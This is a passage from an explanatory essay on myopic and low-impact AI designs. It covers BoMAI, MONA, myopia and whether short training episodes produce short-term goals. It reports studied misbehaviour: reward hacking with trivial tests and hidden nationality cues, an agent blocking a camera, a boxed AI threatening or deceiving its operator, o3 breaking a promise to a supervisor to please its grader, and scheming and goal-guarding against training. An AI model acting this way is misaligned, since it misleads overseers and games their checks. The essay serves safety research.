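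The demands on the model are severe. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator of their environments, and their step-by-step method of computing the sum assumes that nothing happens by chance. Turner and colleagues also gave their planning agents perfect models, and their version without a model failed the off-switch test. A model for the payroll script would need to generate realistic time sheets, including overtime past midnight, and predict how the company would respond to complaints. But an agent with those time sheets could have found the fault by running the script on them.

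Simulated inaction thus remedies foreseen harm more than incidental harm. It would penalize the agent for the January tax rates, which is an improvement. But it has the same drawback as Drexler's penalty on side effects, because an objective that covers later years is no longer bounded in time.

The idle future can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road that will crash if the driver does nothing, so a penalty based on comparison with that future ignores coffee spilled on the seats. Suppose that without the payroll script a night worker would receive nothing on Friday, that a correct script pays $1,000 and that the faulty one pays $985. The faulty script then has the lower impact if the measure counts every change in wages, and both scripts have zero impact if it counts only losses.

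### Tests so far

Most of the evidence comes from gridworlds, which are small simulated grids. Turner and colleagues' full method, which includes simulated inaction, avoided the side effect in all five of their gridworlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the approach to SafeLife, a set of randomly generated game levels in which damage spreads over time. These experiments clarify what the definitions reward, but they provide little evidence about software that a company will run for years. Naiff and Goel reviewed the field in *Low-impact agency* (2023) and still called a formal definition of low impact elusive.

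In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q values with scores from weaker AI reviewers. On 300 programming tasks with a deliberately sabotaged agent, one setting cut the share of accepted patches with a planted vulnerability from 55% to 5%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 29% to 14.3%. The reviewers read the patches, but the method did not simulate the patches' later effects.

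*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects directly, using 201 office tasks and 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both now have successors. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the agent made a change that the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer's email. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was still 12.8%. The benchmark counts changes made during the run and does not estimate the harm they cause. The payroll agent would pass, because it changed only the file it had been asked to write.

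## What it means for an AI to be indifferent to what happens after its episode

Suppose an AI system cares only about the reward it collects before its episode ends. Whether training produces such systems is a separate, empirical question. By Drexler's argument, such a system would have no reason to scheme for the future. It would also have no reason to protect anything that matters only later, such as the wages a payroll script will pay next year.

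### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent for which they could prove something close to this indifference. They were worried that a reinforcement learner capable of taking over the world would ordinarily have a motive to do so, because it would then control the computer that issues its reward and could give itself the maximum for the rest of its existence.

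The boxed myopic agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer has no connection to the outside, and the room blocks every known way for information to leave. At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. If the operator never presses the button, a time limit ends the episode.

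The argument that BoMAI has no use for outside power takes four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and the episode is over by then.
3. The operator has therefore already given every reward that BoMAI was trying to obtain.
4. So no change to the outside world can help BoMAI obtain more of that reward.

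Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to rob a bank after the episode ends. The robbery can't change the rewards she has already entered, so persuading her would only use up steps in which BoMAI could have earned reward.

The argument doesn't cover power inside the room, where BoMAI still gains from anything that makes the operator enter a higher reward, including flattery and deception.

### What the proof assumes

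Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from. The reward might be the number the operator types, or it might be the number the computer stores in a particular memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always matched, so both theories fit BoMAI's experience equally well. An agent acting on the memory-cell theory might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the cell.

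Their solution is to make BoMAI sceptical of theories that need a lot of memory. BoMAI considers a huge range of world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and what reward it will get. Other things being equal, a model's initial weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world during the episode. A model without that connection can treat the outside world as frozen and catch up between episodes, when memory costs nothing. If tracking the outside world takes 20 extra cells and β is 1/2, the dangerous model starts with about a millionth of the weight of the harmless one.

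According to the theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models in which the outside effects of its actions can't influence the current episode's reward. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

These results need strong assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the models BoMAI considers, so BoMAI has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Nobody could build a computer that does this. The room must not leak, and nobody may tamper with the computer. Any sufficiently accurate model that contains the dangerous connection must also require more memory than the true model.

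Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer some preliminary evidence for this last assumption in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they took the smallest neural network that performed above the median. In tasks whose state consisted of two to four numbers, the network's widest layer had between 8 and 24 units. In the two tasks with 24 numbers, it had 400 and 1,600. Larger environments therefore seem to need more memory. But the theorem requires the more specific assumption that adding the outside world to an accurate model of the room always takes extra memory, and they found no existing data that made this kind of comparison.

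The proof also doesn't cover BoMAI's early episodes, before it has settled on the harmless models. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is an intuition, though probably one that most readers would find plausible.

Even if every assumption holds, the operator eventually leaves with whatever BoMAI wrote. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and that the answer will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize a correct one. They think people can work on this problem by trial and error. If an answer turns out to be faulty, the operators can return better informed, and they can spend an episode asking BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal. Trial and error is reasonable for a payroll script, since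 the company can survive a bad one, but it works only if people can recover from the first serious mistake.

### Indifference from one step to the next

Nobody can build BoMAI, but a team at Google DeepMind has trained systems with a related method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. The multi-step kind requires at least two steps, none of which would increase the reward without the others.

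In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in state s_i that maximizes

r(s_i, a) + E[γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i)r_T]

where the first term is the immediate reward, E stands for the expected value, γ discounts later rewards and T is the last step of the episode. An action that earns nothing now can still score well if it leads to high rewards later. Myopic optimization removes everything after the first term, leaving

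r(s_i, a)

This removes the motive to set up later rewards, but it also removes the motive to do useful preparatory work. MONA therefore adds an approval term:

r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a panel or another AI model, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

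Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that when a MONA agent chooses an action a_i, it has an incentive to control r_i^I, r_i^A and s_i, the state that the action immediately produces. It has no incentive to control any later state s_{i+1}, …, s_T or later reward r_{i+1}, …, r_T. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control all of them.

In the proof, an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the action is meant to maximize. Under ordinary training, each state affects the next and every later reward counts, so these chains run through all later states. Under MONA, the action a_i still affects later states and rewards, but those rewards don't count towards the choice of a_i, so no chain through a later state ends at a reward that counts.

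BoMAI is indifferent to what happens after its episode because walls prevent outside events from changing its current reward. A MONA agent's actions can affect its later rewards, but the agent is indifferent to those rewards because training gives the actions no credit for them. Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control r_i^A, so it gains by persuading the overseer that a bad action will turn out well.

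### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, giving both methods the same reward information in the main comparisons.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

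After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was hacking the reward heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted. Its program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

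The test-writing score had a weight of 0.1 relative to the program's score. Suppose that trivial and thorough tests both earn the full 0.1, and that the program will later pass all of the trivial tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ignoring discounting and the length penalty, trivial tests earn a total of 1.1 under ordinary training and thorough tests earn 0.8, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.1 in both cases, so the model has no reason to prefer either kind. The thoroughness presumably came from the model's existing habits.

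The second environment involved simulated loan applications. The model first summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

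0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Across five runs, MONA reached roughly that level and ordinary training exceeded it. Both methods almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. English applicants were always rejected in the data, and the ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for them than for Welsh applicants. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

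This is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information to its own next step, but weaker evidence about the monitor's role. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the model still hid the information in the tone of its summary. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

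The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn both rewards. The agent never learned to do this with a planning horizon of one step, but it did with longer horizons. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop, which shows that MONA can remove a learned hack as well as prevent an agent from discovering one.

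*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) reports a reproduction of the grid experiment. The ordinarily trained agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA with oracle approval, which is computed from a policy already known to do the task correctly, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. These percentages come from result files that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm the published contrast but are not the result of an independent training run. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses a table of values instead of a neural network.

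Heath also replaced the oracle with approval that a small classifier had learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to hack, as Heath acknowledges, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

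### Approval has to be a forecast

Reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan application task on what each summary led to. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which they did not train further, and used the quality of that copy's decision as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the other copy towards the decision that matched the applicant's nationality.

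They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. This is a problem for the simulated futures that Krakovna and colleagues used to measure side effects. If a developer ran a payroll script through five simulated years and used the results as approval, the agent would have a reason to do well in the simulation by any available means, for instance by writing a script that recognizes the simulated time sheets.

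Basing the agent's reward on a forecast avoids this, but the reward then reflects only what the forecaster can foresee. For example, an overseer will give a faulty payroll script a low score if they think to ask about overtime past midnight. Otherwise they will approve it, and the agent has no reason to mention the problem.

The same limit applies to good surprises. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. MONA can still exceed its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after the action, a perfectly optimized MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Even so, they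 don't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacks developers can usually detect and correct.

### Large effects in a single step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Telling users what they want to hear also takes a chatbot only one response. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to detect, if each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

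This is a serious limitation for bounded processes that leave something behind. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. The payroll agent could therefore hand over its entire script in one step, and a program that writes the Slammer worm could hand over all 376 bytes in one. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be safely smaller than what the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm, but they don't know how small that is for highly capable systems. They also acknowledge that long or high-impact steps are very hard to evaluate.

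Splitting the work helps with part of this. If an overseer approves the payroll script one function at a time, the agent has no incentive to put something odd in the first function to exploit in the tenth. But the overtime fault may be in a single line that looks correct, and its effects begin after the last approval.

Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn immediate reward, and then be close enough to the end to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning, which seems right, since few elaborate schemes would happen to earn reward at every step.

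### Why an indifferent agent presses the button

The post *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a simple example to study agents that ignore the future. In each episode, an agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in that episode and −10 in the next.

If the agent gives the next episode's reward a weight of w, pressing is worth

1 − 10w

and the agent should press whenever w is below 0.1. A fully indifferent agent has w = 0, so it presses every time. Over ten episodes it collects 10 points and loses 90, for a total of −80, and leaves a further loss of 10 for the eleventh. Leaving the button alone would have cost nothing.

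In the post, pressing the button is the desired behaviour. An agent that deceives its developers during training gives up reward now to get more later. Leaving the button alone makes the same trade, so pressing it indicates that the agent isn't scheming in this way. But leaving the button alone can just as well represent maintenance. Suppose the payroll agent can finish a minute sooner by switching off the error log, and the company will later spend ten hours tracing a fault that the log would have revealed. If the agent doesn't scheme for next year because it is indifferent to what happens then, it may switch off the log for the same reason.

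No setting of w, the weight the agent gives to what happens after its episode, avoids both problems. If w is high enough that the agent protects the log, the agent also has some reason to acquire resources that will be useful next year. A developer can penalize switching off logs within the episode, but only after anticipating that the agent might do it.

An agent with w = 0 might still not press the button if it believes that its predecessor reasons exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor also pressed and cost it 10 points, so its total is −9. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor also refrained, so its total is 0. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality. Uncertainty about time can also lead an agent to refrain. Suppose that each press takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on, and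 thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, should refrain for its own immediate benefit.

So giving the future no weight is not quite enough to produce the behaviour that BoMAI and MONA rely on. The agent must also treat its choice as having no bearing on what other copies of it do, and must not be confused about where it is. It is unclear how much this matters for real systems, but a developer can't infer an agent's behaviour from its time horizon alone.

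### Threats and bribes

Cohen and colleagues discuss a less obvious risk of indifference. BoMAI could threaten the operator with a disaster outside the room unless she gives it a high reward. Once she gave the reward, BoMAI would have no reason to prevent the disaster, because it is indifferent to what happens outside. They doubt that this is very dangerous, since BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator. She can keep the threat from being carried out by leaving the room and not acting on what she was told.

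That reply is convincing when the operator can do without the output. It is less reassuring when the output is a script that the company needs by Friday, because using the script is how BoMAI's work would reach the outside world.

An indifferent system may also be easy to recruit. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that seek things such as reward or continued deployment. Such AIs are often easy to satisfy, so people or other AIs trying to take power could offer them what they want. An AI that cared about what happened to a company might refuse a bribe to add a back door to the payroll script it was writing for that company. An AI that cared only about reward in the current episode would compare the bribe with the reward for an honest script, if the bribe arrived before the episode ended.

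### Approval today and welfare later

Indifference to the future can also come from the people who score an AI's work. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of individual responses, and raters give their scores long before they could know how a response affected anyone's life. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the resulting focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and argue that it can damage users' thinking, relationships, emotional resilience and sense of control over their lives.

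Their argument resembles the button example. When a chatbot does a student's homework, the student feels relieved that night. The rating reflects that relief, but not any later failure to learn the subject. Training on such ratings therefore favours responses that please people now, even if those responses harm them later.

By itself, this shows only that nothing selects for long-term effects. Those effects could still be good, as when a clear explanation both pleases a user and teaches them something. The harm would be systematic only if the features that please people immediately tended to hurt them over time. Flattery is a plausible example, since it feels pleasant and can weaken a person's judgement.

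Denton and colleagues review other people's studies and report no new experiment. Some of the evidence is fairly direct. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early productivity gains, followed by a gradual loss of expertise. They also cite research in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair the relationship. Other findings suggest benefits. AI companions reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had moderate social networks, and carefully designed AI tutoring may support learning. Some of the broadest claims, such as that chatbots may change how communities remember shared events, rest on researchers' warnings about what could happen.

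Very little of this isolates the effect of training on immediate approval. A diagnostic tool trained purely for accuracy might erode specialists' skills just as much, because people lose practice at tasks they hand over. A direct test would compare two otherwise similar chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and one on judgements made months later, and follow their users for a year. Denton and colleagues report no such comparison. They acknowledge that training is not the only cause of these harms and that long-term effects are difficult to trace to particular features of a model.

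Rewarding an AI for long-term results can also go wrong, as recommender systems show. Platforms first selected content for clicks and views. When these proved poor guides to what users valued, many platforms switched to longer-term measures, chiefly whether people kept coming back. The switch often failed to reduce problems such as addiction, and sometimes made them worse. A system rewarded when a user returns in six months has an incentive to make that user dependent on it, an incentive that a system indifferent to next month lacks.

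MONA's kind of approval would avoid that motive, because the overseer would score each response on its predicted effect and the system would gain nothing if the user actually returned. But the overseer would need good predictions, and Denton and colleagues note that evidence from long-term studies usually arrives after developers have built the model.

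## Whether training on short episodes yields goals that end with the episode

Drexler's argument depends on the payroll agent not caring about the long-term effects of its scripts. A developer who trains the agent only on twenty-minute jobs never rewards it for what a script would have done next year. But this doesn't show that the trained agent won't care about next year, because a training procedure that never rewards such concern doesn't necessarily remove it.

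### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Training is myopic if nothing after the episode affects how the procedure adjusts the system. Cognition is myopic if the trained system gives no weight to anything after the episode when deciding what to do.

Demski (2019), in *Defining Myopia*, offers a way to write down the second property. Let f_n(i) be how much a system's nth decision values the ith reward. A system with episodic myopia has

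f_n(i) = 1 if decision n and reward i belong to the same episode, and 0 otherwise

whereas a system that values all rewards equally has f_n(i) = 1 throughout.

If nothing done in one episode affects the reward in another, both systems do best by maximizing the current reward, so they behave identically and training can't select between them. Demski points out that nothing in this setting pushes a learning algorithm to find strategies that span several episodes. By the same reasoning, nothing pushes it to remove a goal that would lead to such strategies elsewhere. The two systems would behave differently only once they could affect later rewards, which might first happen after release.

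### How long an episode really is

The word "episode" is ambiguous too. Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period in which an action's consequences can affect the system's training updates. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update could have depended on anything after July 1.

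Training can encourage a model to plan beyond what its developer considers an episode, without anyone noticing. In the standard language model architecture, the computation for one word can also help with later words, so training encourages the model to prepare for them. A developer who treats each predicted word as a separate episode might miss this and assume that the model never learns to think further ahead.

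Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode similarly, as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. If the payroll agent gets one reward for writing a script and another for reviewing it, the review is a separate episode, even if both happen in the same session.

By definition, training puts no direct pressure on a system to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode, but Carlsmith stresses that training can still produce a system that does. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects their actions will have in a trillion years, yet some people care about those effects.

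### Why a goal might have no time limit

Carlsmith's basic reason to expect longer-term goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. If an AI has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem, the natural goal for it to learn is to solve the problem, and a solution reached in six minutes would still achieve that goal. Similarly, an AI trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. Until the AI knows that other episodes exist, this goal produces the same behaviour as wanting coins only in the next ten minutes.

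A related argument is that training favours simple goals, and that "get coins" is simpler than "get coins before the ten minutes are up". This is suggestive, but a goal that is short in English may not be simple for a neural network. A goal with no explicit time limit can also be short-term. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants its reply to be honest and doesn't care what the reply leads to.

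So what the goal is about matters a great deal. In a comment on Demski's post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished goals about the state of the world, about the system's own experience and about its output. Hubinger wanted goals about output, which disregard what the output causes. Demski worried that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output on its expected consequences. Hubinger agreed, and narrowed the proposal to goals that don't involve consequences at all. "Write a script that follows the company's pay rules" might qualify, but "see that the company pays people correctly" wouldn't.

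The main argument on the other side is that training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward in the current episode. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics AI spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. That might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but it would earn a low score, so training would make such behaviour less likely. Developers could deliberately create more such situations. But the penalty applies only when a long-term goal leads to different actions than a goal that ends with the episode, and in many short tasks both lead to the same actions.

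Carlsmith adds that an AI may not measure time as people do. If training limited it to 100 clicks and keystrokes per office task, it might learn to finish within that limit. A user could then take a week to reply halfway through a task, and the wait wouldn't count toward the limit. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about how an AI measures time makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely.

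Models might also acquire long-term goals through imitation. Language models first learn to predict human writing, much of it by people with plans for years ahead. A model that can write in the voice of an ambitious company founder can reproduce the founder's concern for the next decade, and later training on short tasks may not remove that ability. This doesn't mean the model has the founder's goals whenever it works on a payroll script, but there is a risk that it adopts such a role and stays in it.

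Developers may also want an AI to have long-term goals. A company could reward an AI today for decisions that its managers expect to raise profits over several years. The AI might learn to please the managers, but Carlsmith notes that if the managers judge well enough, the best way to earn the reward may be to aim for long-term profit. The AI could then learn a goal that extends far beyond a short episode, even though every reward arrives within it. The overseer's forecasts in MONA raise the same possibility. Carlsmith concludes that training an AI to pursue long-term goals, this way or with long episodes, makes goals beyond the episode more likely. Short episodes still help if the developer isn't using them to teach long-term goals.

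Finally, training might favour a longer horizon because it improves performance. Suppose an AI wants only blue stamps but earns reward for stamps of any colour. If it cared about blue stamps in future years, it would have a reason to collect every colour now, so that training wouldn't change its preference for blue. This is called goal-guarding. Carlsmith questions whether training could lengthen the horizon this way, since it works by small adjustments and each one would have to improve performance.

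### Ngo's objection to bounded services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar doubt about Drexler's proposal. He expected highly capable AI to come from agents that learn by interacting with simulated worlds in a fairly unconstrained way, much as humans learned from the real one. A company could use such an agent as a service, but Ngo argued that it would not be bounded in the way Drexler predicts. The agent would still have whatever goals it had acquired in training when it was given a twenty-minute job.

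Ngo also thought that economic pressure would favour such agents. People use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks, so one general system might be cheaper than many specialized ones. Ngo accepted that many services could be naturally bounded and myopic, but was much less sure about an overseer that assigns work to other services. The overseer would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, their disagreement would be about whether that design could compete.

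Ngo's prediction about the kind of system people would use has held up well. Coding agents now run on general-purpose language models that can also translate, give medical information and plan a holiday. But broad ability doesn't by itself imply a long-term goal, as Drexler argued about the translator that knows chemistry. Ngo's objection shows that we can't infer a bounded goal from a bounded job, but it doesn't show that broad training usually produces unbounded goals.

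### Selection across episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms that are supposed to ignore the future really do. Their simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one:

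| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which in effect made each step its own episode, so a myopic agent should defect.

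With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The rule for updating each agent was as myopic as before, but the agents now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A habitual cooperator has usually just cooperated when the agents are compared, so it scores about 0, compared with −1/2 for a habitual defector, and copies of cooperators spread.

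Cooperation also appeared without a population, in Q-learning, where an agent estimates the reward that follows each action. If the agent's previous action were random, cooperating would earn −1/2 on average and defecting would earn 0. But an agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, so the two estimates can stay close together. In three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although a similar plot that Carlsmith reprints from the same work shows this in only two.

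Krueger and colleagues largely prevented cooperation by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent received the benefit of cooperating. In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also caused larger changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users. Moving the recommenders between copies worked less well here and did not solve the problem.

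These experiments provide little evidence about myopic cognition, because each agent in the main prisoner's dilemma test was just a number that set its probability of defecting, which is too simple to care about the future. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode was longer than the intuitive one. That is still a useful warning, because developers also compare many trained models and keep the best. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than each model's own training, which seems right, since choosing the best of 1,000 models supplies only about 10 bits of selection.

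A system with short-term goals can also act to benefit later episodes. As in the button example, it might expect copies of itself to choose as it does, or not know which episode it is in. Training discourages the first kind of reasoning when it lowers current reward, but only while the system is still being updated. Uncertainty can also keep an AI focused on the present. Redwood Research suggests that an AI that cares about reward may act in ordinary use as though it were still in training, because it can't be sure that it isn't.

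### Reward within and beyond the episode

The recent debate concerns AIs whose goal is reward itself. An on-episode reward seeker wants reward only for the episode in which it is acting, while a beyond-episode reward seeker wants reward for a larger "self", such as every copy of the model.

Redwood Research places reward seekers in a broader family of "fitness-seekers", whose goals are closely tied to what training selects for. One kind cares only about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is common for language models, this AI behaves the same as an on-episode reward seeker. Another kind wants to influence how AIs behave after release, and would give up reward now to stay in use. Redwood Research argues that these goals, like reward seeking, are plausible because each is simple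 and fits a wide range of training tasks.

Beyond-episode reward seeking may have an early advantage. Human writing usually treats an AI model as one individual with one name, and developers train models to show a consistent character. When a model first learns to seek reward, it may therefore count all its copies as itself. If the training episodes are separate, doing so does not lower its reward, so the tendency may persist.

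Training pressure changes when episodes interact. Suppose two copies of the payroll agent work on the same program, and each earns reward only for its own part. A copy that stops to help the other loses reward. Training might then narrow the agent's goal to the current episode. This could be a small change, because the two goals differ only in scope. Or training might produce goal-guarding, in which the AI does its own part well now to get reward later.

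One researcher who weighed these arguments in 2026 tentatively gave 55% to on-episode reward seekers and 45% to beyond-episode ones in near-future use. The 45% consisted of 25% for those that guard their goals and 20% for those that don't. The researcher favoured on-episode seekers because near-future models would probably be poor at goal-guarding, their sense of self seemed easy to change, and some training episodes would probably interact. These are one person's judgements, and they assume that the AI seeks reward. Even so, 45% is far too high for a safety argument to rely on the AI seeking reward only within the episode.

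On-episode reward seeking also has a short horizon only if the AI treats the episode as short. Redwood Research points out that an AI might treat its whole deployment as one long episode. If a payroll agent believed this, a twenty-minute limit might not stop it from wanting things that would help it only later.

### Evidence from trained models

The best evidence that training can produce reward seeking is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.

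Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of the model broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flawed scoring shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage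 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what the grader wants, at least in coding, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model looks. An AI would follow the grader whether it wanted approval for its own sake or for some later purpose, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

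### Habits instead of goals

Some people who use these models every day doubt that they robustly seek reward at all. They distinguish goals from reflexes. Someone pursuing a goal changes course on learning that the old method no longer works, whereas a reflex continues regardless. Many chatbots overuse certain phrases, probably because an automated judge once scored them highly. A user can convince a chatbot that the phrases are annoying, but it will keep using them. An AI trying to please its user or a judge ought to adapt.

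On this view, most bad behaviour in ordinary use is reflexive, and models flexibly pursue reward mainly in tasks that look like graded exercises. That would explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in tests, yet some people who use it daily hardly ever see it cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that the testing organization METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

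Other heavy users do see cheating in everyday coding, particularly when agents work alone for hours, so the length of the run may matter more than whether the task looks graded. The o3 results are also hard to explain as fixed reflexes, because the model changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. The doubters largely accept this for tasks that look graded, but how far the behaviour extends to other tasks is still disputed.

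If they are right, asking whether an AI's goals end with the episode is sometimes the wrong question. If a payroll agent writes this year's tax rates into the code out of habit, that habit has no time horizon, but the payslips will still be wrong in January. The same model might also pursue a score when it has tests to pass and behave quite differently when discussing the design with a manager.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

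Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to vary when the reward arrives. One copy of a model would learn from invented documents that single quotation marks get a slightly higher score now, while double quotation marks get much higher scores for the same model in later episodes. A second copy would learn the reverse. An on-episode reward seeker should choose the style that scores higher now, and a beyond-episode reward seeker should choose the one that scores higher later. If the model is acting on reflex, both copies should use the same style. Changing who receives the later reward, from copies of the same model to an unrelated one, would show how broadly the model defines its "self".

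The researchers should repeat this on models trained with separate episodes, interacting episodes and selection between models. If concern for later reward is present early and fades only when episodes interact, it probably came from the model's earlier training on human writing. If it appears only with selection between models, Krueger and colleagues' mechanism is the more likely explanation.

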